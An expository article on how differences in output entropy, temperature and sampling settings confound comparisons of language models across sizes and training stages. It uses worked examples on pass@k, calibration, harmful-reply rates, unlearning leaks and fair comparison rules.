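# How changes in output entropy confound comparisons across model sizes and training stages

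## Entropy, temperature and the probability of unlikely outputs

Output entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the things it could write. The higher a model's output entropy, the more its replies vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Output entropy differs between large and small models, and between the same model before and after the later stages of its training. When a test samples from models, a change in entropy can change the measured accuracy, agreement with survey respondents, consistency across repeated runs and rate of harmful replies, even if the model's ranking of the possible outputs stays the same.

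### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 thus has probability 0.36. Because the product shrinks quickly as replies get longer, almost any particular long text is improbable, even an ordinary one. For example, a reply of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003.

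Evaluators can use a model's probabilities directly or work from sampled text. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe how their widely used testing library implements both methods. In the first, the evaluator supplies a fixed list of answer strings, computes the probability of each given the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In the second, the model generates text and the evaluator grades it. Many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities, so evaluators who use them are limited to the second method and have to estimate probabilities by counting how often each output appears.

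An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 fails to appear in about 90% of batches of 100 samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour's probability is well below 1/n, the share found in n samples is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

### Entropy

For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is

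H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy, measured in bits, is the probability-weighted average of −log₂ p, which is large for improbable outcomes and small for probable ones. Two equally likely answers, (0.5, 0.5), have an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. For (0.9, 0.1), entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when N outcomes are equally likely. Papers that use natural logarithms report smaller numbers for the same distribution; multiplying by 1.44 converts them to bits.

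Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which outcomes they are assigned to. A model that puts 0.9 on "yes" and 0.1 on "no" has the same entropy as one that does the reverse.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature, written T, is a sampling setting that the user of a model can change without retraining it. It raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

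p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A model choosing between three one-token answers might assign 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. At T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so these values become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
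| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00000002 | 0.01 |

Lowering the temperature changes the ratios between the answers' probabilities but never their order. A is twice as probable as B at T = 1, four times as probable at T = 0.5 and 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1. The least likely answer loses the largest share of its probability. Researchers use "sharpening" to mean any shift of probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones without changing their order, whether a temperature setting or further training causes it.

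Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that for a single choice among fixed options, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy. They also restate an older theorem that if one option is more likely than any other, adjusting the temperature gives the distribution closest to the original among all those with the required entropy. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In their illustration, (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) both reach an entropy of 1.3 bits, the first by heating to a temperature of about 2.7 and the second by cooling to about 0.25.

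These guarantees do not extend to whole texts. Sampling software applies the temperature separately at every token, because applying it to the probabilities of complete texts would require a sum over every text the model could write. Mattei and Loureiro illustrate the difference with a two-token model. The first token is a near-even choice, 0.51 against 0.49. The second is also a near-even choice if the likelier token came first, but is 99% certain otherwise. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more common, and so makes the uncertain second choice more common too. As a result, the entropy of the two-token text rises from 1.52 bits at T = 0.5 to 1.55 bits at T = 0.1, before falling to zero as the temperature does. The effect is small and the example contrived, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters for real models, but it is a good reason to measure entropy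 instead of inferring it from the temperature setting.

Near T = 0, the most probable token has nearly all the probability. Greedy decoding always chooses that token, so it produces one text per prompt, apart from hardware noise. That text may not be the most probable one overall. In the two-token model, greedy decoding produces a text with probability 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), although another text has probability 0.49 (0.49 × 0.99).

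### Top-p and tail mass

Another common setting removes unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For the three answers above, p = 0.8 keeps A and B, which together hold 0.9, and gives them 0.67 and 0.33. C's probability falls to zero, so an evaluator can't find it by drawing more samples, as they still could at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves C at 2%.

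Holtzman and colleagues proposed the cut because text sampled at T = 1 from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, drifted into incoherence. They blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. Tail mass is the total probability a model gives to individually unlikely outputs, so anyone who reports it has to state the threshold for "unlikely". If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each position, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token.

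Tail mass is very sensitive to temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 one token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 others have 0.00001 each, so the tail holds 10% of the probability. The tail's share drops to about one in a million at T = 0.5 and rises to 43% at T = 1.2.

### Token entropy and answer entropy

Researchers measure output entropy at more than one level, and the measures can give opposite results. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in a text. Answer entropy is the entropy of a model's final answers across many samples for the same question.

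Suppose a model answers "What is 17 + 25?" in ten tokens. At three positions it gives two words, such as "sum" and "total", equal probability, and the other seven tokens, including the number, never vary. Its token entropy averages 0.3 bits, and it produces eight different sentences equally often. All eight give 42, so its answer entropy is zero. A second model always uses the same ten-token sentence except for the number, which is 42 half the time and 43 the other half. Its token entropy averages only 0.1 bits, but its answer entropy is 1 bit.

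Token entropy and answer entropy diverge in the same way in trained models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per mathematics question from a model before and after a long run of reinforcement learning. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Estimates of answer entropy also depend on the number of samples. An estimate from 32 responses cannot exceed 5 bits, even if the model's true answer entropy is higher, because 32 responses can contain at most 32 different answers.

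To compute answer entropy, the evaluator has to decide which replies count as the same answer. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters and harder for free text. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses a second, smaller language model to group replies that imply each other, then adds up the probabilities within each group. In its example, a model names the capital of France with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. Treated as three separate strings, these replies have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Grouping the two Paris replies gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. On 300 pairings that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, the grouping model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

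### Calibration

Neither kind of entropy measures whether a model's answers are correct. Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which a calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers in which it has 80% confidence. Two models may both put 0.9 on their favourite answer and 0.1 on one alternative for every question in a test, so that both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the first is well calibrated and the second is badly overconfident. A model that always splits evenly between "true" and "false", and is right half the time, is calibrated, but its probabilities don't help distinguish true statements from false ones.

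Calibration can also be measured for individual tokens or whole answers. For whole answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample replies at T = 1, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Some models state their confidence in words, which an evaluator can also compare with how often their answers are correct. Developers often correct poor calibration by fitting the T that makes the correct answers most probable on questions with known answers. This changes the probability of the model's first choice among fixed options, but not which option it is.

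### Training stages and checkpoints

The standard stages of training a language model are, in order, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter rounds on selected material and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no specific training as an assistant.

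Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Preference training then moves it towards answers that people, or other AI systems, judge better. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here the model earns a reward only when a check confirms its output, for instance that a final answer is correct or that code passes its tests. Not every model goes through all four stages; the Olmo 3 release, for example, includes variants that go straight from the base model to RLVR.

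A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in this process. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can run the same test on a model before and after each stage.

### Pass@k

When a test gives a model several attempts at each problem, pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. Pass@1 is its average accuracy on a single attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

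*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which the model's success rates per attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Averaged over these three problems, pass@1 is 36%, pass@10 is 63% and pass@100 is 80%. Most of the gain from 10 attempts to 100 comes from the hardest problem, where the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to 39%. Pass@k with a large k therefore gives weight to correct answers that a single attempt would almost never produce.

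In practice s is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. With one success in 200 samples, this gives a pass@100 estimate of 50%, whereas the simpler formula gives 39%.

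The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at T = 0.2 and the best pass@100 at T = 0.8. A higher temperature helps pass@100 because it makes the attempts more varied, and a hundred near-identical attempts would solve few more problems than one. At T = 0, a hundred attempts solve exactly as many problems as one because, as *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) notes, a model without randomness solves a given question on every attempt or on none.

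### The problem of comparison

Lambert and colleagues publish scores for their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, after each stage of post-training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 63.4% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. On HumanEval, a programming test that they score by pass@10, it scored 95.7%, 97.2% and 95.9%. The DPO checkpoint was the worst of the three on MATH and the best on HumanEval, though its HumanEval lead was only two or three problems. The scores alone don't show whether changes in the spread of the outputs affected these results.

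Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem earlier. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls differences in overall confidence "a primary confounder" that can hide trends between models, and removes these differences by fitting a temperature to each model before comparing them.

Two language models tested under the same settings may score differently because they rank outputs differently, because their probabilities are more or less spread out, or both. Suppose one model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second model, with probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, matches the first at half the temperature. A third, with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, has the same entropy as the first but makes B the most likely answer. A fourth, with 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02, differs from the first in both ranking and entropy. An evaluator who records only how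 often each model answers A will see that the other three differ from the first, but cannot tell whether ranking, spread or both caused the difference.

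## How a change in spread creates or hides a behavioural difference

A few examples with invented probabilities show how much a difference in spread alone can change a model's scores. Each example sharpens the probabilities as a lower temperature would. The results could describe one model at two temperatures, or two models that differ only in spread.

### Stronger leanings

Suppose a model at temperature T = 1 answers "yes" with probability 0.60 and "no" with probability 0.40 when asked whether voting should be compulsory. At T = 0.4, each probability is raised to the power 1/T = 2.5, which gives 0.279 for "yes" and 0.101 for "no". Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.73 and 0.27. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" every time. Depending on the decoding setting, an evaluator would report that the model supports compulsory voting 60%, 73% or 100% of the time.

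Now suppose the same model answers "yes" with probability 0.40 when asked whether cities should ban cars. That probability falls to 0.27 at T = 0.4 and to zero under greedy decoding. Averaged over both questions, the share of "yes" answers is 50% at every setting, so an evaluator who reports only the average sees no change. A consistency test, which measures how often two samples give the same answer, does detect a change. On either question, two samples agree with probability 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 at T = 1 and 0.61 at T = 0.4.

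The shifts cancel exactly in the average only because the two questions mirror each other. If the model favoured compulsory voting with probability 0.90 instead, its average "yes" share would fall from 0.65 at T = 1 to 0.63 at T = 0.4 and 0.50 under greedy decoding. The answers to each question become more consistent while the pooled answers move closer to an even split. Mattei and Loureiro warn that, for classifiers, lowering the temperature is guaranteed to concentrate the answers to a single question, but not the proportions averaged over many inputs.

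### Vanishing rare behaviour

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model responds to a dangerous request with one standard refusal 99% of the time and a harmful reply 1% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the harmful reply is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.01%. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples drops from 63% to 1%.

The same effect can make a model with a stronger harmful tendency look safer. For example, a second model might give the harmful reply 5% of the time if its outputs were as spread out as the first model's, but be sharper by a factor equivalent to T = 0.5. It would then give the harmful reply in 0.28% of samples, against 1% for the first model. People who use the second model as it stands do see fewer harmful replies, but only because its outputs are sharper. Raising its temperature to 2 would bring the rate back to 5%.

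Sharpening can suppress a rare behaviour or make it more common, depending on how likely each harmful output is compared with each of its competitors. If a model could refuse in 990 different ways, each with probability 0.1%, and had one harmful reply with probability 1%, the harmful reply would be its most likely output. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of complete replies would then raise the probability of the harmful reply from 1% to 9%.

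### Crossing scores

Sharpening can also raise a model's score with one attempt per problem and lower it with many. Suppose the right answer to problem A has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each. On problem B, the right answer has probability 0.2, one wrong answer has 0.4 and four others have 0.1 each. Sampling at T = 1/3, which cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, changes the scores as follows.

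| | Problem A | Problem B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, original | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pass@1, sharpened | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Pass@4, original | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Pass@4, sharpened | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Pass@16, original | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Pass@16, sharpened | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The sharpened model scores far higher with one attempt, the same with four and lower with sixteen. Sharpening helps on problem A, where the right answer is the most likely one, and hurts on problem B, where a wrong answer is the most likely. With sixteen attempts, both versions solve problem A almost every time, so problem B determines which one scores higher.

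Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, starts from the fact that the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, 1 − (1 − s)^k, rises with the single-attempt success rate s. The temperature that is best for one attempt at a problem is therefore best for any number of attempts. When these chances are averaged over many problems, the curves for two temperatures can cross as k grows only if the problems respond to temperature differently.

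Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, had made the same observation about single problems. They explained the crossing partly by arguing that higher temperatures make success rates vary more between problems, and that this variation raises average pass@k when k is large. Jeong points out that the variation has the opposite effect, because pass@k has diminishing returns in s, so more variation between problems lowers the score for a given average success rate. For example, sharpening moves the success rates of problems A and B further apart, from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.79 and 0.11, and pass@16 falls even though the average success rate rises. Slocum and colleagues' other explanation is sound: with many attempts, a better chance on hard problems can outweigh some lost reliability on easy ones.

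The best temperature usually rises with the number of attempts, but Jeong constructs a case in which it falls. A fifth of the problems have a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6T per attempt and the rest have 0.2 + 0.6T, for temperatures between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 1 for one attempt, 0.97 for two and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as attempts increase. At T = 1, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time in the larger group and 10% in the smaller group. After several attempts, most of the unsolved problems are therefore in the smaller group, where a lower temperature raises the success rate.

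Real problems show the same two patterns as A and B. Orly and colleagues tested four models on programming, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% at T = 0 and declined as temperature rose, or started at zero, rose to a single peak and then declined. Problem A follows the first pattern and B the second. B's success rate peaks at 0.20 at exactly T = 1, so both sharpening and flattening the distribution lower it.

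A change in spread can greatly affect comparisons between training stages. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports scores on 500 competition mathematics problems for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Under baseline sampling, the base model scored 39.0% and the instruction-tuned model 73.1%, a gap of 34 points. At a temperature of 0.25, they scored 63.1% and 75.4%, a gap of 12 points. Lowering the temperature removed almost two-thirds of the apparent benefit of post-training on this test.

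A sharpened model can keep its advantage over many attempts. Talwar and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned version to produce sharpened outputs. A mild exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, and pass@k declined as they increased the exponent further. Researchers still dispute whether this kind of sharpening causes the crossings they observe after reinforcement learning.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole replies

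When an answer is one token long, lowering the temperature only sharpens the distribution over answers. For longer replies, it can also change which reply is most likely, because sampling software applies the temperature to each token separately. Suppose a model starts its reply with token a (probability 0.6) or token b (0.4). After a, it chooses among four equally likely endings, and after b, only one ending is possible. Each reply that starts with a has probability 0.15, and the single reply that starts with b has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches zero, picks a because it is the likelier first token, and so produces a reply less than half as probable as the one that starts with b.

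| | Original | T = 0.5 at each token | Whole replies squared | T = 0.25 at each token | Whole replies to the 4th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply starting with b | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| Each reply starting with a | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The two methods push the first token in opposite directions. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that they differ in general and show where the difference comes from. Temperature adds up the probabilities of all the replies that begin with a token and then raises the sum to a power α, whereas sharpening whole replies raises each probability to the power first:

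temperature at each token: weight of a first token = (Σ p(reply))^α

sharpening of whole replies: weight of a first token = Σ p(reply)^α

With α = 2, token b has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 under both formulas. Token a has a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 under the first formula but only 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 under the second. Sharpening whole replies therefore favours first tokens that lead to a few very likely replies over those that lead to many unlikely ones.

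*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the usual method of applying temperature at each token "myopic" because it ignores what follows that token. Sharpening the distribution over whole replies always preserves their order of likelihood, as Slocum and colleagues note, but sharpening at each token may not. In the example above, once T drops below about 0.29, each reply starting with a becomes more likely than the one starting with b.

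*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with an earlier paper by Karan and Du, proves that the two methods can put nearly all their probability on different replies, even when replies are only two tokens long. If *a* had a thousand equally likely endings instead of four, sampling at a temperature of 0.1 would produce *a* 98% of the time, while raising the probabilities of whole replies to the tenth power would produce *b* almost always.

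Many different replies can give the same final answer. Suppose the four endings after a are four ways of writing "42", and the reply starting with b says "43". At T = 1 the model answers 42 with probability 0.6. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies keeps the replies in the same order but makes 43 the likelier answer, at 0.64. Anyone claiming that sharpening preserved the order of a model's preferences therefore needs to specify whether they mean preferences over tokens, replies or answers.

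Sharpening whole replies exactly is impractical, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating parts of a reply and using the probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. On the same 500 mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at T = 0.25 and 74.8% with their method at the matching exponent of 4. Lowering the temperature alone therefore produced 19.4 of the 25.2 percentage points gained.

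Talwar and colleagues found that such methods do not reach their target distribution and work mainly by searching for high-probability replies. When they trained models towards that distribution, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% at T = 0.25 to 78.4%, but the base version collapsed into overly short replies. Short replies tend to have higher total probabilities, so sharpening the distribution over whole replies favours them whether or not they are correct.

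### Which scores depend on spread

Common scores differ in how much they respond to sharpening when the order of the answers stays the same.

| Score | Effect of sharpening alone | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single samples | Changes, unless gains and losses cancel | 0.60 to 0.73 on one question, 0.50 both times over two |
| Score under greedy decoding | None from a temperature change; possible if training sharpens whole replies | "Yes" to compulsory voting throughout |
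| Success in at least one of k samples | Rises or falls, depending on the problems and on k | Pass@16 from 0.98 to 0.92 |
| Agreement between samples | Rises for fixed-choice answers | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Distance from a reference distribution | Rises or falls, depending on the reference | 0.15 to 0.02, or 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Probability given to the correct answer | Changes | Average loss from 1.03 to 1.18 bits |
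| Most probable option in a fixed list | None | "Yes" to compulsory voting throughout |

Greedy scores avoid the confound but depend only on the model's top choice. A model gets the same score whether it outputs "yes" with probability 0.51 or 0.99, while a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the score from zero to one.

A change in spread matters most when the output of interest is never the top choice. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) studied unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular information from a trained model. Methods that looked successful under greedy decoding leaked most or all of the information when the researchers sampled instead. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most unlearning evaluations still relied on greedy decoding.

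Even among sampled scores, the average leak rate and the chance of at least one leak measure different things. If a model leaks a password in 1% of replies, the average leak rate stays at 1% however many replies an evaluator draws, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 replies is 63%. Scholten and colleagues' remedy includes training the model to have lower entropy on questions about the removed information. *Leak@k* objects that unlearning should keep outputs diverse while ensuring that the sensitive tokens never appear.

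Neither greedy decoding nor sampling consistently gives models higher scores. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024), greedy decoding scored higher on most benchmarks, but sampling won more often on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness.

Agreement between samples depends only on spread, not on which answer the model prefers. A model that answers "no" 73% of the time is as consistent as one that answers "yes" 73% of the time. More agreement is not always better, because a model's outputs can be too concentrated as well as too spread out, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the similarity among a model's outputs with the similarity among outputs from a target distribution.

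Evaluators who want a model to reproduce the range of human opinion measure how far its distribution of answers is from a population's. With two options, the usual measure, total variation distance, is the absolute difference between the model's and the population's "yes" shares. If 75% of a population favours compulsory voting, sharpening that raises the model's "yes" share from 0.60 to 0.73 reduces the distance from 0.15 to 0.02. If the population is evenly split, the same sharpening increases the distance from 0.10 to 0.23.

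In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 45 models with human answers from 20 datasets. Instruction tuning brought models closer to the human answers on questions where most people agreed and took them further away on questions where people were divided. The researchers attribute the improvement to better instruction following and the worsening to reduced entropy. However, the comparison between stages is not entirely clean because the entropies come from different kinds of output. The researchers read base models' answers from token probabilities but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages in words.

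Scores based on probabilities can change even when average accuracy doesn't. A common one is the loss, the average −log₂ of the probability the model gives the correct answer, where lower is better. If "yes" is the correct answer to two factual questions and the model gives it probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.4 leaves average accuracy at 0.50 but raises the loss from 1.03 to 1.18 bits. Over many questions on which the model gives its first choice 0.60, the same sharpening improves the loss only if the first choice is right more than about 67% of the time. Checking only which listed option is most likely gives the same result at any temperature, provided each option is a single token.

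### Telling sharpening from a changed preference

The answers to one yes-or-no question cannot be used to tell whether a model has become sharper or more inclined towards one answer. If the probability of "yes" on compulsory voting rises from 0.60 to 0.73, the change could come from a temperature of 0.4, or from training that made the model more inclined to say "yes" to everything. The question about banning cars distinguishes the two because its probability of "yes" started below 0.5, at 0.40. Sharpening lowers it to 0.27, whereas training that multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.84 on both questions raises it to 0.55.

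With more questions an evaluator can test for sharpening directly. Under a pure temperature change, the logarithm of the ratio between any two answers' probabilities grows by the same factor everywhere:

ln(p′_i / p′_j) = (1/T) × ln(p_i / p_j)

If training sharpened every question equally, a plot of the new log-ratios against the old ones is a straight line through zero with slope 1/T. A general push towards "yes" shifts the line up. If training sharpened some questions more than others, the points scatter around the line, but each log-ratio keeps its sign. A change of sign means the model now prefers a different answer, which sharpening alone cannot cause. Mattei and Loureiro trace this kind of slope to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecast probabilities varied too much or too little.

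Sampling error complicates the test near an even split. A model that says "yes" with probability 0.52 will give fewer than 50 "yes" answers in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so a reversal on such a question is weak evidence of a changed preference, much weaker than a reversal on a question where that probability began at 0.90.

Theory gives some reason to expect post-training to do more than sharpen the output distribution. In the standard setup, reinforcement learning maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model. Talwar and colleagues explain that the ideal result multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is pure sharpening only if the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the output's original probability.

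Unlike sharpening, a reward for correct answers multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With a factor of 8, the right answer to problem A rises from 0.30 to 0.77 and the right answer to problem B from 0.20 to 0.67. On problem B the entropy falls from 2.32 to 1.58 bits, much as it would under sharpening, but the right answer replaces a wrong one as the most likely. Pass@1 and pass@16 both improve. A fall in entropy after training therefore does not by itself show that the model has only been sharpened.

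Preference training can make a model's output distribution extremely sharp while also reversing which reply it favours. Slocum and colleagues work out the ideal result when 80% of raters prefer one reply to another. At β = 0.1, within the range that developers typically use, training multiplies the odds in favour of the popular reply by (0.8/0.2)^10, or about a million. A model that started with no preference would then give the popular reply 99.9999% of the time. A model that started by giving it 0.1% of the time would give it 99.9% of the time after training. That second model's output entropy would be about 0.01 bits both before and after training, even though its preference had reversed.

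## Four rules for a fair comparison, and the case for each

Evaluators can compare models whose outputs differ in spread in four main ways: give every model the same settings, give each model its best setting, adjust temperatures until the models' entropies match, or compare the models over a whole range of settings. The choice can change the result. With the same settings, one attempt at T = 1, the original model scored 25% on problems A and B of the previous section and its sharpened version scored 45%. If an evaluator tunes each model's temperature for the highest score, both reach about 50%. Their scores are also equal when their entropies match, because the two models differ only by a temperature change.

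### The same settings for every model

The simplest rule is to use the same temperature, top-p value, prompt and number of samples for every model. Anyone can repeat such a test, and the evaluator cannot favour a model by spending longer tuning its settings. Differences in output spread count as part of the models' behaviour, which is reasonable if people will run the models at those settings.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, applied this rule to 105 models. Parikh gave each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1. The models mostly agreed. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the replies to "Pick a word." Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were, based on how often the other models gave them. Each extra bit means a model's answers were, on average, half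 as common among the other models' answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

A model can score high because its most likely answers are unusual or because it samples widely, which produces rare answers more often. Across the 105 models, the share of distinct answers in a model's samples had a correlation of 0.85 with its score. Parikh repeated the test at T = 0 to separate the two causes. WizardLM-2, the fifth most unusual model at T = 1, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94 and came last. Phi-4 fell to 3.32 bits but stayed first. The gap between two DeepSeek versions, v3.2 and v3-0324, shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so about two-thirds of it came from spread.

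Some services ignored the T = 0 setting, so Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt. On this measure, WizardLM-2 fell to 1.95 bits, while Claude Fable 5 stayed at about 1.8. Fable gives its unusual answers consistently. When asked for a cheese, it named gouda all eight times, while most models name cheddar.

The census needed these extra checks because the same temperature can produce different amounts of spread in different models. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's moves in games. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.73 to the base model's entropy, and a further increase to 1.3 added another 0.48. The entropy of a fine-tuned version hardly changed over the same range.

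*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) presents a method for finding the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to generate an existing text. When one model generated the texts and another estimated their temperature, some fine-tuned models consistently overestimated it. This was typical of models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and never happened with base models. Mikhaylovskiy attributes the error to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models, under which ordinary text resembles text sampled at a high temperature.

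Raising the sampling temperature can also help one model and hurt another. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained a model to reduce its own entropy. As the temperature rose, that model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems fell, whereas the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning often improved. A low common temperature would therefore favour the model trained to reduce its entropy, and a high one would favour the models trained by reinforcement learning.

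### Each model at its own best setting

People who use a model can choose a temperature that works well for it, and many developers recommend one. An evaluator who wants to measure models as people use them can follow these recommendations, or try several temperatures on practice questions and use the best one for the real test.

Pan, Lu and colleagues followed developers' recommendations for 32 models in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026). They ran the OLMo models at a temperature of 0.6, the Qwen and Gemma models at 1, and the commercial models at 0. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model gets full credit only if it recalls every documented answer.

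These differences in temperature barely affected the average scores here. Pan and colleagues ran four of the models at both T = 0 and T = 1 with everything else fixed. The share of questions with full credit changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or about five questions. The closest two models were two points apart, so the ranking stayed the same. However, the score is an average over single replies, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. The models may therefore have answered individual questions differently at the two temperatures, even though their averages were stable.

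The best temperature changes with the number of attempts, so Chen and colleagues (2021) compared Codex models of different sizes at one temperature for pass@1 and a higher one for pass@100. Both scores rose smoothly with size. Keeping the best pass@1 settings when allowing more attempts can lower scores. In *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), the combination of temperature and prompt wording that gave Codex its best pass@1 lowered its pass@10 by 16 points and its pass@100 by 43.

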